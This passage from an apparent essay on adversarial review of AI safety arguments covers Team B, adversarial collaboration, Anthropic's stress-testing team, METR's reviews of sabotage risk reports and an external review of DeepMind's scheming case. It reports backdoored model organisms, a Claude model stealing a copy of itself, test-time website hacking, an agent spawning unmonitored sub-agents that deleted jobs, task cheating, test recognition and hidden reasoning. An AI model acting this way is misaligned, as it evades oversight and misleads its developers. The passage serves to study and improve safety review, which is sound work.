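In 1976 the CIA tried something close to what Nemeth recommends. Conservative critics thought its yearly estimates of Soviet nuclear forces were too relaxed. A board of outside advisers to the president pressed for a competing assessment, and the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed. Team A was the government analysts who normally wrote the estimate. Team B was three panels, mostly of outsiders, who could see the same secret evidence. One panel studied air defence and another studied missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied what the Soviet Union wanted and caused nearly all the controversy.

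Pipes's panel was independent of the analysts it criticised, and its members sincerely held the views they argued for. Its own report said that they had been chosen for taking "a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the official consensus. They argued that the CIA was mirror-imaging, or assuming that foreign leaders think much as one's own do. American leaders saw nuclear weapons mainly as a way to prevent war, so the CIA assumed that Soviet leaders did too. The panel thought Soviet leaders were preparing to fight a nuclear war and win it.

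This was a reasonable challenge to an assumption that the analysts shared, but the panel's own conclusions were flawed. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the Soviets had built fewer than half that many. It also looked for evidence that the Soviet navy could detect American submarines without using sound. It found no such system, and suggested that the Soviets might therefore have deployed one that nobody had noticed. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat who later compared the declassified reports with what happened, judged that almost all of the panel's criticisms were wrong and that the errors always exaggerated the threat. The CIA's own estimates had also exaggerated how fast Soviet forces would modernise, so on that point Team B pushed the analysts further from the truth.

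The Senate's intelligence committee complained in 1978 that the panel represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. No Team C argued that the CIA was too alarmed. The agency needed critics on both sides to find errors in either direction. The panel could find only cases where the agency had understated the threat, and it reported them throughout the agency's work.

For a safety argument, one might prefer critics who err towards alarm, since overlooking a dangerous model is usually worse than delaying a harmless one, but a company soon learns to ignore critics who object to everything. The reasoning about the missing submarine detector can also recur with AI models. If the model scores low on the power-grid exercises, a critic can say that it is hiding its abilities. That may be true, and researchers take the possibility seriously. But if the critic treats a high score as proof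 of danger and a low score as proof of deception, no result could count against the critic's view. The two sides need to agree on what would settle the question before they see the score.

### Agreeing on the test in advance

Kahneman, who had grown tired of exchanges in which academics attack each other's papers and nobody changes their mind, proposed adversarial collaboration instead. He, Mellers and Ralph Hertwig (2001) set out rules for it after trying it themselves. In outline:

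1. The opponents agree on what they disagree about, and on a test that bears on it.
2. Before the test, each says which results would change his or her mind, at least a little, and how he or she would explain an unwelcome result.
3. They choose a neutral arbiter, who keeps the data and settles disputes.
4. They accept that the first test may be inconclusive, and each side may propose another.
5. They publish together, whatever the result, and say where they still disagree.

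Kahneman later used the approach to settle a dispute about his own work. In 2010, he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stops rising once their household earns about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found that it goes on rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth worked on the conflict together, with Mellers as the go-between. They noticed that most people in the 2010 survey said they had been happy the day before, so its questions couldn't distinguish degrees of happiness and in effect measured unhappiness. If so, happiness should level off with income only among unhappy people, which they could check in Killingsworth's data from more than 33,000 employed adults.

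Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) found that pattern. Among the least happy 20%, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among everyone else it kept rising. Kahneman had drawn too broad a conclusion from a coarse measure, and Killingsworth had missed the levelling-off because he looked only at the average. Both were excellent researchers who had checked their own work, but neither found his mistake until he had to explain the other's result. They reanalysed existing data, however, which is a weaker test than a new study on agreed terms.

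Other disputes are harder to settle. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to work out why they disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each side understood the other better, but most of their disagreement was about events decades away, which no test they could run that year would have settled.

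The power-grid claim is much more like the dispute about happiness. Its author and a critic who sincerely doubts it could choose the amateurs together, decide which tools the amateurs may use and for how long, and include the hard exercises that the team had dropped. Before the test, the author would write down the score that would make them withdraw the claim, and the critic would write down the score that would make them accept it. If the critic can't name a score, the test may not be able to change their mind.

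## Internal review teams at AI companies

A critic and the person who made the power-grid claim can agree on a test only if the critic can use the unreleased model and question the engineers. Colleagues already have that access, so some AI companies have made criticism part of an employee's job. The best documented example is Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, though nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic.

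### What the stress-testers do

Evan Hubinger started the team in early 2024 with two colleagues to red-team Anthropic's methods for judging whether models are dangerous and its work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Other people run the company's standard tests. For the power-grid claim, they would set the exercises and record the score, and the stress-testers would ask whether a low score justifies releasing the model. If Anthropic's whole plan for making AI safe won't work, the team is supposed to prove that to the company and to everyone else.

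Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the team a formal role in the company's decisions. The talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* describes a version of the policy that required Anthropic to ask internal teams for feedback on every report about a model's capabilities or about safeguards. The feedback went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision. The team therefore had access to the evidence and to the people in charge, but it could only advise them, and it depended on the company for its pay and appointment.

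The team also builds or looks for models that misbehave, which it calls model organisms, and studies them much as biologists study a disease in mice. In one study, the team trained models to write insecure code when it appeared to be the following year, and ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Planting a known flaw in this way helps test safety arguments, because any argument that would have passed such a model as safe is flawed. The talk also gives a second use for model organisms. If nobody learns to make good safety arguments for very advanced systems, a working example of a dangerous model might persuade people to pause.

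### What the authors found by writing

In 2025 Anthropic practised writing the kind of safety argument that its policy might later require. The argument, presented in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. A model might tamper with safety research, for example. The argument mainly concerned Claude Opus 4, then the company's most capable model.

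*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes work that took about six months and produced some 60 pages. Most of the last several months went to finding out who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, whether an automatic system would page anybody, and how quickly that person would respond. This required talking to hundreds of people.

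The authors found a problem with file permissions, the settings that control who can read or change a file. Nobody had been tracking it, but it mattered to two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe they were trying to rule out. Presumably the people who looked after the files and the people who worried about sabotage by a model weren't thinking about each other's concerns. The authors had to connect file permissions to sabotage because they had to write down what would stop the model on each route.

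They also had to give up their planned argument, which would have made separate cases from inability, trustworthiness and control. Bowman says the case from inability had become dubious because current models can do quite scary things when nobody is monitoring them. He thought the case from trustworthiness almost worked, but the authors couldn't rule out rare cases in which something makes a model depart from its normal character. No leading developer had all the monitoring needed for the case from control. The authors instead defended a few dozen smaller claims and combined them separately for each route.

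This is good evidence that people find flaws when they have to write an argument out, but writing may not be enough by itself. Anthropic had worked on such arguments for more than two years and had written detailed ones about hypothetical future models, but Bowman says that working on a real model changed the team's focus dramatically. That makes sense, since problems like neglected file permissions can be found only by examining a real company. The authors also knew that two sets of reviewers would read the draft, which may have made them more careful. Bowman led the work and wants other developers to copy it, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether the six months were well spent.

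One reason for scepticism is that the argument changed a lot but still reached a reassuring conclusion. Another is that Anthropic had already released the model in May, so no finding could have delayed the launch. Still, the finished text includes doubts that people who only wanted to reassure might have left out. After each of its three main claims, Anthropic (2025) considers whether the model could have distorted the evidence by deceiving its testers. It admits that the testers may not have got the model's best performance on the sabotage tests. It also names the route to harm it was least able to rule out, in which the model leaks the company's secrets.

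### What the internal reviewers added

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review. Bowman says that the Stress-Testing team had all the information the authors had, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. Anthropic also asked the team to judge whether the company had good reasons for cutting passages from the public version. Technical staff across the company could read those passages, so an engineer who remembered a dropped test could in principle have noticed that the argument didn't mention it. But it wasn't these readers' job to object to the 60 pages, and Klein's silent workshop suggests that many of them would have said nothing.

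The internal reviewers agreed that the risk was very low, though Bowman says they disagreed with some of the framing. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that both the internal review and METR's separate review questioned some of the arguments and evidence. They finished their main draft on 20 August and the final version on 26 October, and say their edits in between were meant to clarify the situation as it had been that summer, not to introduce new safeguards.

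The exercise as a whole also led the authors to substantially revise their account of how a model might cause a catastrophe, and led Anthropic to change how it trains models, partly so that a model's written reasoning would more faithfully reflect what it is doing. Bowman and colleagues credit the drafting and the two reviews together for these changes, so it is impossible to say how much the Stress-Testing team contributed. The authors didn't accept every objection. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but published without waiting for a consensus.

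The insiders also missed that Anthropic's training had probably discouraged its models from revealing harmful information in their written reasoning, which matters a great deal if a safety argument relies on people reading that reasoning. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's admission that internal miscommunications about this became clear only when METR asked questions. Access to the evidence didn't help the insiders much here, because colleagues who each think they know the answer have no reason to ask the questions an outsider has to ask.

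Anthropic didn't keep its internal review entirely separate from METR's. It gave METR an unredacted draft of the internal review (METR, 2025), and again shared a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review when METR assessed the sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). This lets METR check the internal reviewers' work, but it may also draw METR's attention to the same problems and away from others, which would make the two reviews more likely to share errors. METR could avoid this by writing down its own concerns before reading the internal review.

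### Details and strategy

Reviewers can check every step of a safety argument without asking whether the company's plan makes sense. Critics have raised this worry about the Stress-Testing team. Its study of insecure code showed that ordinary safety training might not be enough, but Anthropic wasn't relying on that training alone. It was already investing in interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a model. Anthropic would have found it more uncomfortable to learn that interpretability fails on deceptive models, or that AI systems doing alignment research make subtle mistakes that people can't catch.

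The pilot report depends on at least one belief of this kind. It lists a leak of Anthropic's secrets as a route to catastrophe because, as *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* explains, Anthropic believes that its own work makes catastrophe less likely. A reviewer could spend weeks estimating the chance of a leak without asking whether that belief is true, and someone who thought it false might not have taken a job at Anthropic. The company's August 2026 report, which the blogger thezvi (2026) goes through in *Anthropic Risk Report*, has only eight routes and no longer includes the leak, though the change may have had nothing to do with a reviewer.

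One reply to the critics is that the team's mandate includes showing that Anthropic's strategy won't work, if that is the case. Some of the team's research also bears more directly on the company's central beliefs. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* mentions an experiment in which Claude often decided to steal a copy of itself, and did so more often after further training. This result casts doubt on the assumption that current models don't scheme, although it shows only what Claude does in a situation the researchers set up.

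People at Anthropic also argue about the company's main conclusions. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", while saying that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior people argued on both sides, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). This information comes from a review of the draft that Anthropic had asked Claude to write.

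Changing the review procedure might help more than giving reviewers a bolder mandate. When reviewers only look for flaws in an argument, its authors decide what it covers. The reviewers could instead write a "risk case", their own argument that the model is dangerous, and make the authors answer it. This would replace devil's advocacy with something like dialectical inquiry. The experiments with business students and managers didn't settle which method is better, but the researchers had already defined the problem for the participants. In a safety review, part of the difficulty is working out what the problem includes.

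### Eleven months without a safeguard

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block help with biological weapons, to screen conversations with its models. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers had not been running on the platforms that outside contractors use to give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody could have noticed the failure by reviewing the flags.

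In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, Anthropic published the first Risk Report under the third version of its policy, which rated the risk as very low. Anthropic now says that the rating should have been low rather than very low, and that the report did not treat the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk. A reviewer could have checked every sentence about the classifiers and still missed the problem, because it was on a platform that the report had left out.

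These platforms had another failure besides the classifier gap. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work. The classifier gap ended the same month, but The Next Web doesn't report that the tip led to the gap's discovery.

Anthropic then looked for signs that anyone had exploited the gap. It used a model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the contractors' side of the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

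This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the rest. If 19 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in five. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 flagging the right conversations, and Anthropic was checking its own failure. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but concluded there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

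*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes another failure that internal checks didn't catch. An employee gave an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents, which Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover. People found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

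thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice if its models were behaving badly. During earlier tests, its models had unintended access to the internet and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back and look. Its safety argument relies partly on the claim that monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, so these cases count against the argument even though none of them was a catastrophe.

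These gaps don't show that Anthropic's internal review is worse than anyone else's. As thezvi says, the company revealed much that it didn't have to. A company that looked less hard or published less would appear to have fewer gaps, just as Edmondson's better-led hospital wards appeared to make more mistakes.

### A third line

Finding the missing classifiers required listing every place where people could use the models and checking that the safeguard worked in each one. This work is tedious and requires no theory about how AI might cause a catastrophe. In many industries, internal auditors do this kind of work.

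Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, suggested in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) how AI companies could copy this arrangement. Behind the first and second lines he puts a third, internal audit. Auditors are employees, but they report to the board of directors and not to the executives, and they check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs. On the contractor platforms, the work might divide like this:

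| Line | Who | What they would check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | The engineers who run the classifiers | Whether a test request gets blocked on each platform |
| Second | A review team | Whether the safety argument covers every platform, and whether its reasoning holds |
| Third | Internal auditors | Whether the engineers really ran those tests, and whether anyone acted on the review team's objections |

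In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett adds that auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers. The drawbacks he lists are that audits slow people down, that executives can gain control of the auditors, and that auditors have to be able to recognise a bad practice. Arthur Andersen's standards group is a warning about executive control. Bad practices are particularly hard to recognise in AI because it has so few settled rules, so auditors would probably be better at finding a disconnected classifier than a bad threshold.

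In April 2026, Anthropic formally required regular briefings to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that elects some of its directors (Anthropic, 2026). But the company gives the briefings, so it can't tell the trustees about a gap it hasn't noticed. An internal auditor could look for such gaps.

OpenAI's second line is the Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, this group of senior staff reviewed reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards and made recommendations. OpenAI's leaders appointed the members and made the final decision, which the board could reverse. Employees could request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. As at Anthropic, the reviewers advise the executives who appoint them.

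Google DeepMind's policy of February 2025 likewise relied on internal councils to approve plans for handling dangerous capabilities. Microsoft's AI red team, which dates from 2018, had tested more than 100 products by early 2025. It mostly attacks products, so its findings are evidence for or against a safety argument rather than a review of one. All of these descriptions come from the companies. An outsider can learn from them who is supposed to check what, but not how often a reviewer has found a serious flaw.

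In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its internal red team to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. These programmes pay outsiders who report flaws. To find out whether it has succeeded, Anthropic would have to compare what the two groups find, which could produce better evidence about internal red teams.

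The same records could help it estimate how many flaws both groups miss. Suppose the insiders find 40 flaws and the outsiders find 30, with 20 on both lists. The insiders have then found two thirds of the outsiders' flaws. If they find two thirds of all flaws, there are 60 altogether:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together, the two groups have found 50 different flaws, so about 10 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the two groups find flaws independently. If insiders and outsiders tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. Anthropic should therefore treat the 10 as a minimum.

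## What outside reviewers found in AI companies' safety arguments

The same calculation would work for a safety argument if an internal team and an outside reviewer each listed its flaws without seeing the other's list. Anthropic's staff and METR have both reviewed several of the company's safety arguments, but METR saw the internal review each time. Any overlap between their lists could just mean that METR had read Anthropic's.

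METR has published reviews of three of these arguments: the pilot sabotage report (October 2025), a sabotage report on the later model Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026), and the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report (May 2026). Each time, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but found fault with the argument.

METR asked whether Anthropic had clearly explained the evidence for each main claim, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself believed it. It also graded its own objections. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, a significant one casts real doubt on some claim but leaves the conclusion standing, and a critical one would probably overturn the conclusion. METR has not called any issue critical in these reviews, but this is limited evidence that Anthropic's arguments are sound, because METR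 may believe a conclusion for reasons other than Anthropic's. For example, if the power-grid exercises were worthless but a reviewer had separately watched the model fail at much easier break-ins, the reviewer could still accept the claim and grade the objection as significant rather than critical.

### The pilot report

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025, and Anthropic revised the report repeatedly over the next two months. METR still had three significant objections at the end.

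METR's main objection to Anthropic's safety argument for Claude Opus 4 was about deception. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so any deceptive plan would have shown up somewhere in its writing. METR thought this might be true of complicated plans but not of simple habits, which a model could pick up in training and follow without writing anything down. METR's second objection was that the model might be able to tell when someone was testing it, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. The third was that Anthropic hadn't explained why it considered some kinds of sabotage, such as tampering with safety research, too complex for the model, when they might be quite easy if the company took no precautions.

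Some of the minor objections show how evidence can look relevant when it isn't. Anthropic cited the model's weakness against trick prompts as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans, but METR thought the two had little to do with each other. Anthropic also cited trials in which auditors found the faults that researchers had planted in a model. This didn't surprise METR, because the faults were broad and easy to trigger. The trials didn't show whether the auditors would find a rare or subtle fault. Planting flaws in a safety argument to test its reviewers would have the same problem if the flaws were too obvious.

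An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one lists 9 and 3. The drop from 23 issues to 12 doesn't measure how many flaws were fixed, partly because some of the issues in the published review are new. If three of the 12 were new, for example, then 14 of the original 23 had gone, not 11. Anthropic also dealt with some points that METR had raised in conversation or in other written messages, and these may not have been on either list. An objection can disappear without anyone correcting a flaw, because the company persuades the reviewer that the objection was mistaken or deletes the sentence it referred to. Both counts also leave out any flaws that METR missed.

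### The answer that Anthropic withdrew

Much of the information a reviewer needs about a model is available only to the people who trained it. Early in the review, METR listed the assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to say whether it could confirm each one, with a short explanation. One was that Anthropic hadn't trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on tests for dangerous abilities. Another was that the company knew nothing else a researcher would consider essential. METR asked for the document to be open to Anthropic's employees, so that people with relevant knowledge could notice a false answer. METR wasn't allowed to publish the answers.

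Several of the assumptions concerned the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. People and programs check this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, the model may keep them but stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that it had put only negligible training pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

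This is the best evidence in the three reviews that an outsider can improve a safety argument. METR's question led the people with access to look for evidence that METR probably couldn't have found itself. The correction also mattered to the rest of the argument, because METR's main objection, that a model might not write down its motives, is stronger if training discouraged the model from doing so. But if METR had accepted the first answer, the checklist would have made a mistake look like a confirmed fact.

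To test Anthropic's answers, METR got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could then contact volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published the review, METR had interviewed one person, whose account didn't differ much from the company's.

One interview is weak evidence that employees agree with the company's answer. If one in ten of the employees who know about a subject would contradict that answer, a single interview has a 10% chance of reaching one of them, and METR would need 22 interviews for a 90% chance of reaching at least one. These figures assume that METR picks people at random, but those who volunteer to talk to a reviewer may not be typical.

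METR also had to take some of Anthropic's claims on trust. It couldn't directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into training Opus 4 than earlier models. When METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it, Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of its policy being broken in ways related to sabotage, which only Anthropic could know.

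### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", though it had two major disagreements about the evidence. Anthropic revised its report after reading a draft, and METR reviewed the revised text in a second review with the same title (2026).

METR's first major disagreement was about Anthropic's tests for dangerous goals, which hadn't found any. Many of these tests put the model in artificial situations, and METR expected that models could recognise them as artificial. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the tests hadn't caught. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different set-ups and checks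 for the two models. Cheating on a programming task is also much less serious than sabotage, but METR was concerned that if the tests had missed this, they might have missed something worse.

The other disagreement was about what the model could do. A company that argues that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm needs evidence that sets an upper limit on the model's abilities, and Anthropic's main evidence was a small survey of its staff. METR also wanted more predictions that a test could prove wrong, such as which long tasks the model would fail at.

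METR listed the issues that Anthropic's revision removed, which makes this a better test of outside review than the pilot. The revision took about a week and removed two significant and six minor issues, leaving six significant and nine minor ones. For example, Anthropic had assumed that dangerous goals would mainly come from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), and METR had pointed out that they could also come from earlier stages of training. After the revision, METR fully agreed with the claim that relied on this assumption. Both major disagreements remained. Rewriting can fix a gap in the reasoning within a week, but finding out whether a model recognises tests, or establishing a real limit on its abilities, requires new experiments.

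One of the remaining issues would have been easy to fix. In the pilot report, Anthropic listed the assumption that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. The new report left it out, though part of the argument still depended on it. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, but it was still missing after the revision. A reviewer who hadn't read the pilot report could easily have overlooked the omission, which is one reason to keep the same reviewer from one report to the next.

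Anthropic also told METR privately about a mistake that had made Opus 4.6 look more dangerous than it was. The mistake was in a test of how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. According to METR, Anthropic said that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model would probably do worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

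METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the original report instead of its review of the revision. This makes sense for anyone who wants to know how well companies criticise themselves, because someone who read only the corrected report and the shorter list of objections would think that the authors had found more of their own mistakes than they had.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is its harshest of the three. The danger here is that AI systems take over research and development and speed it up enough to cause a catastrophe. In outline, Anthropic's argument was:

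1. Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. So it is not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is a good early warning for other dangerous kinds of research.
4. So the risk that Opus 4.6 causes a catastrophe by automating research in any field is very low.

Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for them to say much about the first step, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could. The fuller story is this:

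| Stage | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| First answers | 11 said it was unlikely, 3 said it was likely, and 2 said it was already possible |
| After Anthropic contacted the last five | 15 said it was unlikely, and 1 had never answered the question directly |
| What Anthropic reported | None of the 16 believed the model met the threshold |

Anthropic explained that the person who hadn't answered directly was clearly talking about something else. That may be true, but a missing answer isn't a "no", and METR (2026) counted the mistake as a significant issue that it expected Anthropic to correct. Even a sceptical outsider can repeat a company's mistake if it sees only the summary. METR had looked at the same survey for its March review and written that all five people changed their answers. It learned about the missing answer from Anthropic only during the later review, when it also received more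 detail about how the company had followed up.

It was reasonable for Anthropic to ask the five what they had meant. Some had apparently been thinking of an easier threshold, and METR saw no sign in the summaries it received that anyone had pressured them strongly. But Anthropic followed up only on the alarming answers. Some of the other 11 might have been thinking of a harder threshold, and a second conversation could have changed their minds too. Lucas admitted to the same kind of one-sided checking in his study of extraverts.

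The answers would have been weak evidence even with an even-handed follow-up. The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would both have chosen it, so 16 such answers can't show that the chance is very low. The survey's title and introduction also presented it as a way to decide whether the model had reached one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, and the heading above the key question mentioned capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do. Its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity also made it doubt that people judge such effects well.

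METR objected to the later steps too. If AI systems ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction, AI development could speed up enormously without being fully automated. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that AI research would serve as an early warning for work in biology or cybersecurity. METR thought it probably would, but said it lacked the expertise to investigate this properly.

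METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because it had tested the model itself, and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it was automating a field of research. Without this additional evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the issues critical.

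### Why a bad argument for a true conclusion matters

Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect matters even if its conclusion was correct, partly because a company is likely to use the same method on its next model. The team that stopped its model from running code may be right that the model is harmless. But if it tests the next model the same way, that model could also get a low score even if it is harmful.

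The earlier formula for a red team that finds nothing shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can do a researcher's job, and that a survey never raises a false alarm. If the survey would detect this ability 95% of the time, a reassuring result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it would detect the ability only 40% of the time, the chance falls to about 6%. If the model then turns out to be harmless, the company may conclude that the survey works.

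The evidence that persuaded METR also came too late to help much with a decision about release, because it depended on months of public use. Anthropic's argument didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and Anthropic expected assessments like the survey to become much more ambiguous.

Some of METR's recommended improvements would take very little effort. Anthropic could let people write down any percentage, or at least offer "less than 1%" as an answer. It could use neutral wording, survey more people, and report how long each of them had used the model. It could also track figures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficient its algorithms are becoming. Anthropic could have thought of most of these changes by imagining that the survey had misled it and asking how, but we can't tell from the premortem experiments how likely it would have been to do so.

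### How much the METR reviews prove

METR wrote all three reviews, and all three cover one company, Anthropic, which invited them and could have vetoed publication of the two from 2026. METR agreed with the conclusion each time, so the reviews can't show what would happen if METR thought a model was dangerous. They also don't show how much METR added to the work of Anthropic's own team, because METR had read that team's reviews.

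This doubt applies less to the withdrawn answer about training, because the insiders had missed the mistake until METR asked. But METR learned about that mistake, and about the missing survey answer, because Anthropic told it. A company that wanted to mislead its reviewer could have stuck to "negligible" and not mentioned the survey. A METR researcher has acknowledged that the pilot review had to assume good faith on many points, and that METR's current methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to game them. The reviews are therefore fairly good evidence that outsiders can catch honest mistakes, but hardly any evidence that they can catch deliberate deception.

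### A safety case from Google DeepMind

METR had private documents and could question Anthropic's staff. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review based on little more than a published paper. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

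The safety case was about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm in this way when the company used it internally:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and would also need at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
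3. So it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The safety case's conclusion follows if its premises are true. Barrett and colleagues first examined what its terms meant. DeepMind's paper didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "internal" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. It was also unclear whether anyone had used the safety case to decide about releasing the model or whether it was only research.

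The reviewers then challenged the first premise. DeepMind had reasoned that causing severe harm would require such stealth because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people. The paper cited "threat modelling and examples" for this, but the reviewers found no formal threat model or worked example. They also found counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, the faulty change caused harm without stealth because it went through a channel with a lot of power and the normal checks failed.

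The $460 million loss in the Knight Capital example is less than half the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. DeepMind could also reply that both cases were accidents, while its argument was about deliberate sabotage. This reply isn't very strong, because if a harmful change can get past the checks when nobody is hiding it, a saboteur might not need to hide one very well. But DeepMind could still defend a narrower claim, perhaps that a model would need great stealth to cause severe harm repeatedly or to avoid being shut down afterwards.

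The reviewers thought the tests didn't fully support the second premise. The results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably show the abilities in DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use, where it might have other tools and more information. The power-grid claim has the same weakness, because it uses a score on some exercises to conclude what an attacker could do with the model.

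Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter bias in DeepMind's safety case. They made their own list of ways the model might cause harm and wrote three counter-cases arguing that DeepMind relied too much on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model rather than the organisation using it. These counter-cases are close to the "risk case" that an internal review team could write. They also had people read the safety case individually before discussing it, and recommend that reviewers decide which parts are weakest before seeing the developer's own view.

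The DeepMind review has limits. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a real deployment decision, which may be unfair if DeepMind meant it as research. They concluded that their structured method had helped them find important problems, but one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop the method. They also said they had found some grounds for rejecting the case very early, so a careful first reading might have been enough to find those. The review doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and DeepMind didn't have to answer the counter-cases.

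Reviewers with access to a company's private evidence found different things from those without it. Barrett's team could not have discovered a mistake in how a company trained its model, because the evidence wasn't public. METR had access to such evidence, but it largely worked from Anthropic's list of routes to catastrophe, whereas Barrett's team had to make its own. With one review of DeepMind and three of Anthropic, we can't be sure that access caused the difference. Still, a company could get the benefits of both access and an independent list by having reviewers write their own list of risks before it gives them any documents.

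### Who chooses what to review

Time limits what reviewers can find. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single round of comments on a published paper. SecureBio had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra, although it was testing a model rather than reviewing a written argument.

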